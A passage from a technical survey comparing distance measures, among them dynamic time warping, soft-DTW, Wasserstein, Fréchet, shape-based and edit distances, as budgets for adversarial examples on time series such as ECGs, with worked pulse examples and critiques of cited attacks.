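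Noise reduced accuracy more than the timing edits did when the attacker had full access to the network. Carlini and Wagner's method reduced accuracy on digits from 98.9% to 0.69%, while the timing edits reduced it to 25.5%. The timing edits were more effective when the researchers passed the same altered digits to a transformer that neither attack had used. They reduced its accuracy from 98.2% to 68.8%, while Carlini and Wagner's noise reduced it only to 97.1%. On a set of 3,755 Chinese characters, the timing edits cut a transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, and none of the noise-based attacks brought it below 90%.

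This attack suits handwriting because a reader sees the pen's path but not its timing. An ECG shows time on its horizontal axis. If the recording is sampled 300 times a second, deleting one reading shifts everything between it and the next insertion 3.3 milliseconds earlier, and deleting thirty in a row would cause a shift of a tenth of a second. A cardiologist might not notice the smaller shift but could well notice the larger one, especially if it made the beats irregular.

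In the pulse example, deleting a zero before the pulse and inserting one after it turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The pulse keeps its shape and arrives one step early, but d_smooth is 1.2, the same as for the one-step delay, and the edit also scores as rough under the other difference formulas.

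## Dynamic time warping as a distance for adversarial examples

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can stretch or compress time before it compares two signals, so it gives the same early pulse a distance of zero from the original. It was first used in speech recognition to match words spoken at different speeds.

### The cost table

Write z for the altered signal x_adv. DTW pairs the readings of x with the readings of z and adds up the squared differences of the pairs. The list of pairs, called the alignment path, is a route through a table with one row for each reading of x and one column for each reading of z. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives three rules for it:

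- the path starts at the first reading of both signals and ends at the last reading of both;
- it never goes back in time;
- each step moves one row down, one column right, or both at once.

A reading may therefore have several partners, but never none. DTW is the cost of the cheapest path:

DTW(x, z) = minimum over paths P of the sum of (xᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs (i, j) in P.

Trying every path is hopeless for long signals. Two signals of six readings already allow 1,683 paths, by a formula that Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, give, and the number grows exponentially with length. Dynamic programming avoids the search. The cheapest path to any cell must come from one of three neighbouring cells, so

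C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)},

where C(i, j) is the lowest cost of reaching cell (i, j) and cells outside the table count as infinite. The bottom right cell gives the DTW distance. For the pulse and its one-step shift, the table looks like this:

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 1 | z₅ = 0 | z₆ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
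| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros form a path from corner to corner. This path pairs x₂ with both z₂ and z₃ to account for the extra time before the pulse in z, and then pairs the two peaks.

| Altered version | DTW | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.06 | 0.06 |
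| Zigzag | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Shift | 0 | 2 |
| Pulse deleted | 1 | 1 |

Stretching does not reduce the distance for the offset or the zigzag. Each of their six readings differs from both 0 and 1 by at least 0.1, so the sum of squared differences cannot fall below 6 × 0.01 = 0.06.

The fixed ends also affect the distance. Moving the pulse two steps later keeps the distance at 0, but moving it three steps later puts it in the last position, where z₆ = 1 must pair with x₆ = 0. The distance is then 2, the same as squared L2.

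### Different signals at distance zero

DTW does not measure how long a value lasts. The wide pulse (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) is at distance zero from the original because the single peak can pair with all four high readings. In general, two signals are at distance zero whenever they become identical after each run of equal readings is reduced to a single reading.

This also breaks the triangle inequality. A flat line is at distance 1 from the original pulse and 4 from the wide one, although the two pulses are at distance 0 from each other. A certificate that covers everything within a DTW distance of 2 from the flat line would cover the original pulse but not the wide one. Taking square roots changes the distances to 1, 2 and 0, which still violate the inequality. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives a shorter example with signals of different lengths: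 (1), (1, 2) and (1, 2, 2).

On an ECG, duration can determine the diagnosis. A main spike that lasts longer than about 120 milliseconds suggests that the electrical signal is spreading too slowly through the heart, but DTW can match a wide spike to a narrow one while adding little to the distance.

DTW can also miss a raised ST segment. A crude heartbeat might be (0, 1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the spike passes through 0.1 on its way down. Holding the signal at 0.1 for three more readings gives (0, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0). The DTW distance between the two is zero because all the raised readings can pair with the single 0.1 in the original.

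DTW can also ignore changes in rhythm. The series (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) has evenly spaced pulses, and moving the middle one a step earlier makes them uneven, but the DTW distance between the two series is zero. DTW could therefore miss the irregular beats of atrial fibrillation. Real recordings contain noise and rarely repeat a value exactly, so the distance would be small rather than zero, but the change could still fit within a small perturbation budget.

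### Never more than the matching Lp distance

The diagonal path, which pairs x₁ with z₁, x₂ with z₂ and so on, is always available. Its cost is the sum of (xᵢ − zᵢ)², which is the squared L2 distance. DTW is the minimum cost over all paths, so it is never larger than the squared L2 distance. The same argument works for any p if the costs are |xᵢ − zⱼ|ᵖ and DTW is the p-th root of the total, as defined in *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008). For L∞, a path's cost is the largest difference between the values it pairs.

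DTW thus addresses the complaint that Lp norms are too strict. A DTW budget of 0.01 allows the one-step shift but not deleting the pulse, a combination that no L2 budget achieves. The same budget also limits the zigzag's amplitude to 0.04.

DTW also helps with the sine wave sped up by 2%, which L2 puts farther from the original than a flat line. With a square root, DTW keeps the flat line at a distance of 67 but reduces the faster wave's distance from 95 to below 10. That distance does not fall to zero because the extra cycle has no counterpart in the original.

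The complaint that Lp norms are too permissive also applies to DTW, because at any given budget DTW admits every jagged perturbation that Lp admits. A defender can lower the budget, since it no longer has to allow for delays, but a lower budget restricts smooth changes of height as much as jagged ones.

A low DTW distance is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to see. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) use DTW to compare their attack with PGD on a heartbeat dataset. The average DTW distance between the altered and original signals is 0.64 for their attack and 1.17 for PGD, and they interpret this difference as much greater similarity to the originals. However, across ten datasets, their perturbations were also much smaller, at about 5% of the data's range compared with 23% for PGD. A smaller perturbation tends to produce a smaller DTW distance whatever its shape.

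### Gradients and soft-DTW

An attacker who minimises a distance needs its gradient as well as its value. Cuturi and Blondel explain that DTW has a gradient when the optimal warping path is unique, and that this gradient equals that of the summed squared differences along the path. With continuous data the optimal path is nearly always unique, so the common description of DTW as non-differentiable in papers on attacks is slightly too strong.

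The gradient of DTW can jump when the optimal warping path changes, which can hinder gradient descent. Suppose the original signal is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the altered signal is (0, v, 1, 1). Since v can pair with a 0 or a 1, DTW is the smaller of v² and (1 − v)². As v rises past 0.5, the slope jumps from +1 to −1.

Soft-DTW removes them by replacing the minimum in the recurrence with a smooth version:

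softmin(a, b, c) = −γ · log(e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + e^(−c/γ)).

Soft-DTW considers every path and gives more weight to those with a smaller total distance. Its constant γ is positive, and as γ approaches zero, soft-DTW approaches ordinary DTW. Its gradient with respect to an altered reading zⱼ is the sum of 2(zⱼ − xᵢ)·Eᵢⱼ over i, where Eᵢⱼ is the total weight of the paths that pair xᵢ with zⱼ.

Because of the smoothing, the soft-DTW between a signal and itself can be negative. For a flat six-point signal, 1,683 paths have cost zero, so at γ = 1 the value is −log 1,683, or about −7.4. The signal closest to the original under soft-DTW is also not generally the original itself. At the top of a pulse, soft-DTW gives some weight to pairs that match the peak with lower neighbours, so the gradient pulls the peak down. Penalising soft-DTW in an attack therefore slightly favours flattening peaks, even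 when this doesn't help fool the network, though the effect fades as γ shrinks.

*Soft-MSM* (2026) describes a correction, the soft-DTW divergence:

D(x, z) = softDTW(x, z) − ½ softDTW(x, x) − ½ softDTW(z, z).

It is never negative and is zero when x = z, but it needs three tables instead of one.

### The cost on a real ECG

For a recording of 9,000 readings, the table has 81 million cells. A program that computes only the distance can discard old columns as it goes. The gradient of soft-DTW requires the whole table, which takes 324 megabytes at four bytes per cell. By comparison, d_smooth uses only 8,999 differences.

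Chen and colleagues timed their attack on the same processor and the same ECGs, and one iteration took 12.28 seconds with soft-DTW and 0.05 seconds with either d_smooth or L2. An attack takes hundreds of iterations, and 300 would take about an hour with soft-DTW and 15 seconds with d_smooth. Their study with people needed 600 examples for each distance, which would have taken more than three weeks to produce with soft-DTW on one such machine. They left soft-DTW out of that study, so it doesn't show how people would have judged DTW-based attacks.

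They also wrote that soft-DTW is hard to speed up with a graphics processor (GPU), but later software shows that it can be done. Each cell depends only on the cells above it, to its left and diagonally above and to the left, so all the cells on a diagonal from bottom left to top right can be computed at once. For series of 9,000 readings, this replaces 81 million successive calculations with 17,999 rounds. *fastabx* (2025), a library for speech research, uses this method for ordinary DTW.

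*SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch* (Shapira Weber and Freifeld, 2026) applies it to soft-DTW. The first open-source GPU version for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, came out in 2020 but handled at most 1,024 readings. It ran longer series on the ordinary processor, so it would not have helped with Chen and colleagues' ECGs. The 2026 version removes that limit. On an old graphics card, it computed the distances and gradients for 32 pairs of 2,048 readings in 1.07 seconds. Scaling that time by the number of cells gives about 0.65 seconds per pair at 9,000 readings, which is optimistic because the measured times grew faster than the number of cells.

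An attack based on soft-DTW is therefore practical on newer hardware for a moderate number of ECGs, but it still takes far more computation than one based on d_smooth.

Besides being slow, the soft-DTW attack left suspicious spikes in the one recording Chen and colleagues show. These were less severe than the damage from L2 but worse than that from the combined smoothness and L2 distance. One example can't settle the ranking, but the spikes are unsurprising because soft-DTW is never larger than DTW, which is never larger than squared L2. A spike that produces a small squared L2 distance therefore produces a soft-DTW distance that is no larger.

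### DTW-AR: fixing the path in advance

Belkhouja and colleagues avoid the table altogether. Their attack, DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness), picks a random alignment path P before it starts and keeps it throughout. The distance along that path is

dist_P(x, z) = the sum of d(xᵢ, zⱼ) over the pairs (i, j) in P,

where d is the cost of a pair, such as the squared difference. Since DTW is the minimum over all paths, dist_P can never be smaller than DTW. If the attack keeps dist_P within a budget, DTW is within it too. A path through an n × n table has at most 2n − 1 pairs, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the signal.

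Fixing a path means choosing a particular distortion of time. For example, the path (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6), (6,6) pairs most original readings with the altered reading one step later. Under this path, the shifted pulse has the lowest dist_P, 0, while the unaltered original has a dist_P of 2. The penalty therefore moves the altered signal towards a warped copy of the original, while the search for a misclassification moves it away from that copy.

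DTW-AR produces many adversarial examples from one time series by using different alignment paths. On five datasets, between 87% and 100% of the examples made with different paths were farther than a set threshold from all the others made from the same series. This variety is useful for training, but it does not show that any of the examples resemble the original.

The attack minimises the sum of two losses. The first pushes the network towards the target class and stops once that class leads by 5 logits. The second is

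α₁ · dist_P(x, z) − α₂ · dist_diagonal(x, z).

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the Euclidean distance from the original grows. Belkhouja and colleagues want examples that an L2 attack would miss, and they found that this term helped to fool networks trained on standard attacks. But it also weakens the limit on the perturbation. If the path pairs an altered reading zⱼ with only one original reading, xᵢ, then zⱼ contributes α₁·d(xᵢ, zⱼ) − α₂·d(xⱼ, zⱼ) to the loss. On the flat line between heartbeats, xᵢ and xⱼ are nearly equal, so with equal weights the two terms nearly cancel and the loss hardly limits zⱼ. If α₂ is larger than α₁, the loss keeps falling as zⱼ moves farther away.

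Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for their attacks. For training examples, they drew α₁ from 0.1 to 1 and α₂ from 0 to 1, so α₂ could be larger than α₁. With full access to the network, DTW-AR reached the chosen class every time on the five main datasets. But the published algorithm does not take a distance budget as an input, so this success rate gives little information about how far the signals had to move.

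### Paths near the corners

Some paths ruin the signal. The most extreme path runs along the whole top row of the table and then down the last column, pairing the first five altered readings with x₁ and the sixth with every original reading. In the pulse example, the lowest-cost signal along this path is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.17), which no longer contains the pulse.

Belkhouja and colleagues saw the same problem in one of their own examples, where a path close to a corner produced a signal that no longer resembled the original. They therefore exclude cells near the two off-diagonal corners. This is sensible, but it means that they do not rely on DTW alone to keep a signal similar.

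### How tight is the bound?

The distance along a random path could be far above DTW. For the unaltered pulse, the distance along the path is 2, while DTW is 0. Belkhouja and colleagues state in their second theorem that, by the end of the attack, the path they fixed becomes the optimal one, so dist_P equals DTW.

The proof assumes that minimising the sum makes each pair's cost as small as possible on its own. This fails when one altered reading is paired with several original readings that have different values. For example, the path (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (6,5), (6,6), which stays close to the diagonal, pairs z₂ with both x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. With squared costs, the best choice is z₂ = 0.5, so the best signal is (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.5 along the path. Pairing x₂ with z₁ instead lowers the total to 0.25, so DTW is only half of dist_P even at the exact minimum.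 The first loss, which pulls the signal towards the target class, can widen the gap further.

The theorem may still be roughly right in practice. On a heartbeat dataset, Belkhouja and colleagues measured how far the optimal path was from the fixed one, averaged over several random paths, and the difference shrank towards zero as the attack ran. The upper bound holds regardless. If the bound is loose, DTW-AR may miss some examples within the budget, but it never underestimates a signal's DTW distance.

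Belkhouja and colleagues also say that they could not test an attack based on exact DTW because DTW is not differentiable. Cuturi and Blondel's analysis suggests that they could have, by finding the optimal warping path at each iteration and following its gradient. Belkhouja and colleagues did time that path calculation, including two accelerated versions, and DTW-AR was orders of magnitude faster per iteration. DTW-AR was still slower than the Carlini and Wagner attack.

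### Is a larger set of candidates a better one?

Belkhouja and colleagues base their main theoretical argument for DTW on their first theorem, that the signals within a DTW distance of ε from x include all those within a squared L2 distance of ε, and others besides. They conclude that DTW suits time series better than L2. Liu and colleagues repeat the point about the larger set in their work on DTW certificates.

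The theorem is correct, since it follows from the diagonal path, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Any distance with lower values admits more signals at the same budget. For example, halving the squared L2 distance admits more signals but does not make it a better measure of shape.

Lemire describes a variant of DTW that drops the rule against going back in time, so a reading may pair with any other. It gives a distance of zero between an ECG and the same readings in scrambled order. The same reasoning would still favor this variant over ordinary DTW for time series, because its distance is never larger.

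A larger set is useful to an attacker, and a defender should know about it if people would accept the extra signals. The theorem does not establish whether they would. The set includes the shifted pulse, but also the wide spike, the raised ST segment and the uneven rhythm.

The evidence that DTW preserves labels is a pair of two-dimensional maps like those Belkhouja and colleagues drew for L1 and L∞. The classes overlapped under L2 but separated better under DTW. A distance that keeps classes apart leaves more room for a budget that does not cross between them. But the maps cover only one dataset, and two-dimensional maps can mislead. They also contain mostly ordinary recordings, whereas an attack searches the space between them. A gap between two clusters does not show which class a person would give to a signal in that gap.

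Their own accuracy figures suggest a less favourable answer. To justify studying neural networks, they also tested a classifier that gives each series the class of its nearest neighbour under DTW with limited warping.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour under DTW | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial Fibrillation | 38% | 40% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 95% |
| ERing | 85% | 94% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 70% |
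| RacketSports | 75% | 86% |

For 44% of the Epilepsy series, the nearest recording under DTW belonged to another class, so good separation on one map does not hold for every dataset. A budget large enough to reach that nearest recording would include a real change of label, though an attack may need a much smaller budget. The comparison does not include L2, so it is not evidence that L2 is any better.

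### Limiting how far time can stretch

The usual way to handle examples like the wide pulse is to restrict the warping. The Sakoe–Chiba band, or warping window, allows reading i of one series to be matched with reading j of the other only if |i − j| ≤ w. When w = 0, only the diagonal is left and DTW becomes the Lp distance. As w grows, the distance falls or stays the same.

In the pulse example with w = 1, the distance is still 0 for the one-step shift, 2 for the two-step shift, and 1 instead of 0 for the wide pulse. *Elastic bands across the path* (2018) reports that windows also make nearest-neighbour classification more accurate, because they prevent pathological matches.

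A window saves computing time as well. On a 9,000-reading ECG sampled 300 times a second, w = 30 allows shifts of up to a tenth of a second and leaves about 548,000 cells to fill, roughly 1 in 150. Lemire gives a tenth of the series length as a typical window, but on this recording that would be 900 readings, or three seconds, and DTW could match a feature to one several heartbeats away. Liu and colleagues use nearly as large a share, with w = 4 for segments of 50 readings.

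Even a window of a tenth of a second can be too wide. Suppose a patient's beats are one second apart, and an attacker moves them alternately a tenth of a second early and a tenth late. The gaps between beats become 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, yet every shift fits within the window and adds almost nothing to the distance. A window of w = 3 prevents this, since no gap can then change by more than 20 milliseconds without increasing the distance. But it also produces a large distance when the whole recording is delayed by a tenth of a second, even though the rhythm is unchanged.

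The band limits how far each beat moves, but the rhythm changes when neighbouring beats move by different amounts. Another restriction, the Itakura parallelogram, comes closer to limiting these differences. *Application and development of advanced mathematical tools for population and time series* (2025) describes it as a limit on the slope of the path. The slope is the rate at which one signal's time runs relative to the other's. The limit would have to be tight, because a path that lets time run at double speed can halve the gap between two beats.

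The right window therefore depends on both the diagnosis and the sampling rate, and someone who knows the signal has to choose it. No window rules out the jagged perturbations, because every band contains the diagonal path.

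## Wasserstein distance and other measures, with a comparison of all of them

DTW does not penalize stretching a signal in time, whereas the Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to how far each part of the signal has to move. Each signal is like a row of heaps of earth, with each heap as high as the reading at that position. The distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the number of steps it moves.

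In one dimension the best plan follows from running totals. Let Rᵢ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵢ. If Rᵢ is 0.3, the altered signal has 0.3 too much earth in its first i positions, and that amount has to cross to the right of position i. Each crossing is one step, so the total work is

W(x, x_adv) = |R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₙ|.

| Altered version | Running totals of δ | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 2.1 |
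| Zigzag | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 |
| Shift | 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |

Moving the pulse two steps costs 2 and moving it three steps costs 3, whereas the L2 norm is 1.414 in every case.

The earth analogy only works if both signals have the same total. The offset breaks this rule, because its last running total is 0.6 and there is no deficit to absorb that surplus. The formula still returns 2.1, which is the work needed to carry the surplus to an imaginary seventh position. This makes the result depend on the direction of time. Deleting the pulse gives 4 when it is in third place but would give only 1 in last place. Z-normalising both signals solves the problem because each then adds up to zero, and it also removes the offset. Some readings become negative, which heaps of earth cannot be, but the formula still applies because it depends only on δ and measures the work of moving surpluses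 to deficits.

### Slow changes cost the most

Running totals reverse the differencing that d_smooth relies on, so they divide a sine wave's amplitude by the same factor that differencing multiplies it by. At 300 readings a second, the running totals of a 1 Hz wave therefore swing 48 times as far as those of a 50 Hz wave with the same amplitude.

Compared with a zigzag of the same height, the square wave of ±0.1 that flips every 50 readings has a fiftieth of the d_smooth but fifty times the Wasserstein distance. Doubling the sampling rate quarters the d_smooth of a slow change but quadruples its Wasserstein distance.

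Yet researchers proposed both measures as closer to human perception than Lp norms, and the two cannot both match how people see the same chart. The Wasserstein distance fits the view of Gu and colleagues, who expect people to notice a shift in level sooner than a rapid oscillation.

On the thirty-second ECG used earlier, with 30 spikes of 1 millivolt, delaying every spike by a tenth of a second gives a Wasserstein distance of 10,800. A zigzag of ±2.4 millivolts gives the same distance, although it swings more than twice the height of the spikes in each direction and would hide them. A breathing drift of 0.15 millivolts gives a distance more than ten times as large. A limit large enough to allow the harmless delay therefore also allows the obvious zigzag, but excludes the ordinary drift.

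### What happened when an attack minimised it

Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, put the Wasserstein distance into a Carlini and Wagner attack. The thesis compares it with L2, L∞ and weighted mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein, on four networks and three public sets of single heartbeats. To keep the comparison fair, Wessell chose settings at which each attack fooled the network about nine times in ten, then averaged the distances over the successful examples. For the convolutional network on the ECG200 dataset, the averages were:

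| Distance the attack minimised | L2 | Wasserstein | DTW | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 4.414 | 0.214 |
| L∞ | 0.029 | 0.079 | 10.286 | 0.203 |
| Wasserstein | 0.079 | 0.006 | 12.386 | 0.566 |
| L2 and Wasserstein, equally weighted | 0.022 | 0.040 | 5.001 | 0.251 |

The Wasserstein attack achieved by far the smallest Wasserstein distance but the largest values on every other measure. The equal mixture was slightly worse than plain L2 on every measure, including Wasserstein distance.

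The results on the other networks are less clear. On a fully convolutional network, the L2 and Wasserstein attacks both had an L2 distance of 0.079. On a residual network, a mixture with three-quarters of the weight on Wasserstein reached an L2 distance of 0.006, while the attack that minimised L2 alone reached 0.023. That shouldn't happen if each search finds its optimum. Each search ran for only 50 steps from a random start, so differences of this size may come from the search rather than the distance measure.

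It is also unclear which Wasserstein distance the table reports. Each entry of δ is the difference between two neighbouring running totals, so the L1 norm is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. But for the Wasserstein attack in the table, Wessell gives an L1 distance of 0.197 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.006. Either the two columns must use different scales, or the Wasserstein column must use another definition.

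An illustration in the thesis suggests a different definition of Wasserstein distance. It shows two similar curves with an L1 distance of 24, an L2 distance of 2.45 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.25. The L1 and L2 distances fit a constant gap of 0.25 over 96 readings, the length of an ECG200 series, but the running-total formula would then give a Wasserstein distance of 1,164. The value 0.25 results from treating each curve as an unordered collection of readings and measuring the work needed to turn one collection into the other. Under that definition, an ECG with its readings scrambled is at distance zero from the original. If the experiments used that definition, they did not test the running-total formula that Wessell prints.

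### Fréchet distance: the longest gap on the best path

The Fréchet distance, which Wessell only measured and did not attack with, is easiest to picture as a leash. A person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, and the distance is the shortest leash that lasts the whole walk. *Time warping with Hellinger elasticity* (2026) describes it as independent of parametrisation, meaning that the speed at which someone traces each curve does not matter. For two lists of readings x and z, it uses the same alignment paths as DTW but keeps only the largest gap:

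F(x, z) = minimum over paths P of the largest |xᵢ − zⱼ| among the pairs (i, j) in P.

The Fréchet distance is 0.1 for both the offset and the zigzag, and 0 for the shift. A single reading raised 0.1 above the top of the pulse would also give 0.1, because the number of altered readings has no effect. The Fréchet distance never exceeds the L∞ norm, just as DTW never exceeds its matching Lp norm. That probably explains why Wessell's L∞ attack had the smallest Fréchet distance on all four ECG200 networks.

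Unlike DTW, the Fréchet distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If we chain an alignment of x with y to an alignment of y with w, the largest gap along the chain is at most the sum of the two largest gaps. DTW adds up the gaps, and the chain may count the same large gap many times. The Fréchet distance is still zero for some pairs of different signals, such as the narrow and wide pulses.

This applies when the comparison uses only the values of the readings. If time is included as a second coordinate, a delay also increases the Fréchet distance, by an amount that depends on the scale of the axes.

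### One shift for the whole signal

The shape-based distance (SBD) of Paparrizos and Gravano (2017), in *Fast and Accurate Time-Series Clustering*, slides one signal along the other and keeps the best match:

SBD(x, z) = 1 − maximum over shifts s of (Σ xᵢ zᵢ₊ₛ) / (‖x‖₂ ‖z‖₂).

They z-normalise both signals first. The result ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. The offset scores 0 and the zigzag 0.022. The shift scores 0.033, because sliding a six-point signal by one step pushes a reading off the end. This edge effect is tiny on a long recording.

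*The Clustering Occupation Kernel (CLOCK) Method for Time Series* (2026) contrasts SBD, which only shifts a series, with DTW, which stretches and compresses it. This difference matters for heart rhythm. If the middle pulse in (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) moves one step earlier, the DTW distance between the original and changed series is 0, but the SBD is 0.5 because no single shift lines up all three pulses.

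Paparrizos and Gravano give another example from ECGFiveDays, a set of heartbeats recorded from one patient on two days. The trace begins with a sharp rise in one class and a gradual rise in the other. DTW blurs this difference by matching as many rises and falls as possible, while a single shift of the whole trace reveals it. Across 85 datasets, SBD was about as accurate as DTW with a warping window and needed no tuning. It is also much faster, because the fast Fourier transform takes time proportional to n log n to compute the match at every shift, where n is the length of the series.

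SBD has two weaknesses as an attack budget. It does not change if the whole signal doubles in height. Also, apart from edge effects, SBD at any given shift is proportional to the squared L2 distance between the normalised signals, so it gives the zigzag the same score as its rearrangement into a single step down.

### Edit distances: paying for every stretch

Edit distances come from comparing words, where one counts the letters to insert, delete or replace. Their versions for time series use a table like DTW's but charge for steps off the diagonal. In move-split-merge (MSM), which *Soft-MSM* sets out, the cost of reaching a cell is

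C(i, j) = min{C(i−1, j−1) + |xᵢ − zⱼ|, C(i−1, j) + split or merge, C(i, j−1) + split or merge}.

A split duplicates a reading, and a merge removes a duplicate. Either adds a fixed amount c to the distance if the reading's value lies between those of the previous reading and the reading it is matched with in the other signal. Otherwise, it adds c plus the difference from the nearer of those two values. With c = 0.1, shifting the pulse gives a distance of 0.2, from one split before the pulse and one merge after it. The offset, the zigzag and the wide pulse each give a distance of 0.6, although DTW places the wide pulse at distance 0.

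MSM partly solves the rhythm problem that warping windows leave open, because each stretch adds to the distance. Suppose an ECG has 30 beats and is flat between them. Delaying the whole recording by a tenth of a second takes 30 splits at the start and 30 merges at the end, which gives a distance of 60c. Moving the beats alternately a tenth of a second early and late takes 60 splits or merges between each beat and the next, which gives about 1,800c. MSM therefore places the irregular rhythm thirty times as far from the original as the uniform delay, but the user still has to choose c and adjust it to the sampling rate.

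MSM is also a true metric. It has no usable gradient where a split or merge penalty changes form, so *Soft-MSM* smooths both those penalties and the minimum. On 112 datasets, Soft-MSM grouped series better than soft-DTW did, but the experiments did not include adversarial examples. *Time warping with Hellinger elasticity* penalizes stretching differently, and its running time grows with the cube of the series length. Comparing two ECGs of 9,000 readings takes about 1.5 trillion steps.

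Two older measures are edit distance on real sequence (EDR) and edit distance with real penalty (ERP). EDR counts two readings as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance, so a zigzag smaller than the tolerance adds nothing to the distance. ERP penalizes an unmatched reading according to its distance from a fixed value, usually zero. As *Sensitivity Assessing to Data Volume for forecasting* (2024) notes, ERP satisfies the triangle inequality, but EDR is not a metric.

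### Comparing summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa drop the comparison of readings and compare summaries. They choose statistics g₁, …, gₘ and require

|gₖ(x_adv) − gₖ(x)| ≤ εₖ for every k.

Their attack minimises the sum of these differences plus a term that pushes the network towards the target class. The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (how extreme the outlying values are).

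With skewness as one of the statistics, the offset scores 0.15, because it raises the mean by 0.1 and the root mean square by 0.05. The zigzag scores 0.27, mostly because it changes the skewness. The shift scores 0, as does any other reordering of the readings.

Belkhouja and Doppa tried one statistic that depends on order, autocorrelation, which measures how closely a series resembles a delayed copy of itself, but they did not keep it. They selected statistics by how well the attack's search converged on each constraint. This is a sensible way to get a working attack, but it is unrelated to what people see. Their main visual evidence is a set of two-dimensional maps in which the altered series mostly lie closer to the originals than those made by PGD.

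They also build the altered signal from a polynomial in x, with separate coefficients for every reading. For a single signal, an unrestricted additive perturbation δ can produce any example the polynomial can, because δ can be the difference between the altered signal and x. Their argument that the polynomial reaches examples an added perturbation cannot is therefore mistaken in this case. The polynomial can make a difference when an attacker applies one set of coefficients to many signals.

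### Distance to a class instead of to the original

Wang and colleagues, whose TSFool attack first appeared in 2022, ask how well an altered signal fits in with the rest of its class. Their camouflage coefficient is

(‖x_adv − m_true‖ / d_true) / (‖x_adv − m_wrong‖ / d_wrong).

m_true is the average of all signals in the original class, and m_wrong is the average of the class the network wrongly predicts. Each d is the typical distance of a class's members from their average, and dividing by it corrects for some classes being more spread out than others. Suppose the altered signal is at distance 3 from m_true, where 2 is typical, and at distance 4 from m_wrong, where 4 is typical. The coefficient is then (3/2) / (4/4) = 1.5. Wang and colleagues regard an attack with a value above 1 as a failure, because the altered signal fits the wrong class better and the network's prediction is no longer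 surprising.

The coefficient helps judge whether an adversarial example keeps its label rather than how close it stays to the original. Another patient's ECG with the same diagnosis could get a low value without resembling the original trace. In effect, the coefficient tests whether a classifier that picks the nearest class average, after correcting for spread, would keep the old label, so it can be no more reliable than that classifier. It is less useful for judging whether a series looks natural. The class average scores a perfect 0, but averaging heartbeats whose spikes fall at slightly different moments gives a blurred beat unlike a real one.

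On ten datasets, TSFool averaged 0.81, against 0.94 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, 0.99 for PGD and 1.08 for the fast gradient sign method. Part of the lead comes from the choice of targets. TSFool looks for a real signal that the network misclassifies even though it sits well inside its own class, and moves a correctly classified neighbour towards it. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks on the same neighbours, PGD improved to 0.87. The Boundary Attack, a black-box method that searches along the border between two classes, scored better than TSFool, at 0.62. However, it fooled the network only 39% of the time.

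### The measures side by side

The pulse values in this table are for the offset, the zigzag and the shift, in that order. DTW uses squared differences, SBD is computed after z-normalisation, MSM uses c = 0.1, and the statistics include skewness. "Amplitude bounded" means a budget limits how high or low the altered signal can go. The table omits the camouflage coefficient because it needs whole classes.

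| Measure | Pulse values | Changes that score zero | Effect of jaggedness | Amplitude bounded? | Running time | Gradient | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.245, 0.245, 1.414 | None | None | Yes | n | Yes, except at δ = 0 | Yes |
| L∞ | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | None | None | Yes | n | Only through the largest entry | Yes |
| d_smooth | 0, 0.038, 1.2 | Offsets and ramps | Raises it | No | n | Everywhere | No |
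| DTW | 0.06, 0.06, 0 | Delays and stretches | None | Yes, near the original's range | n² | Where the best path is unique; soft-DTW everywhere | No |
| Wasserstein | 2.1, 0.3, 1 | None | Lowers it | Yes, but loosely | n | Where no running total is 0 | Yes |
| Fréchet | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | Delays and stretches | None | Yes, near the original's range | n² | Only through the largest gap | No, but the triangle inequality holds |
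| SBD | 0, 0.022, 0.033 | Offsets and rescaling | None | No | n log n | Where the best shift is unique | No |
| MSM | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | None | None | Yes, near the original's range | n² | Smoothed version | Yes |
| Statistics | 0.15, 0.27, 0 | Any reordering | None | Yes, but loosely | n | Yes, unless the signal is flat | No, but the triangle inequality holds |

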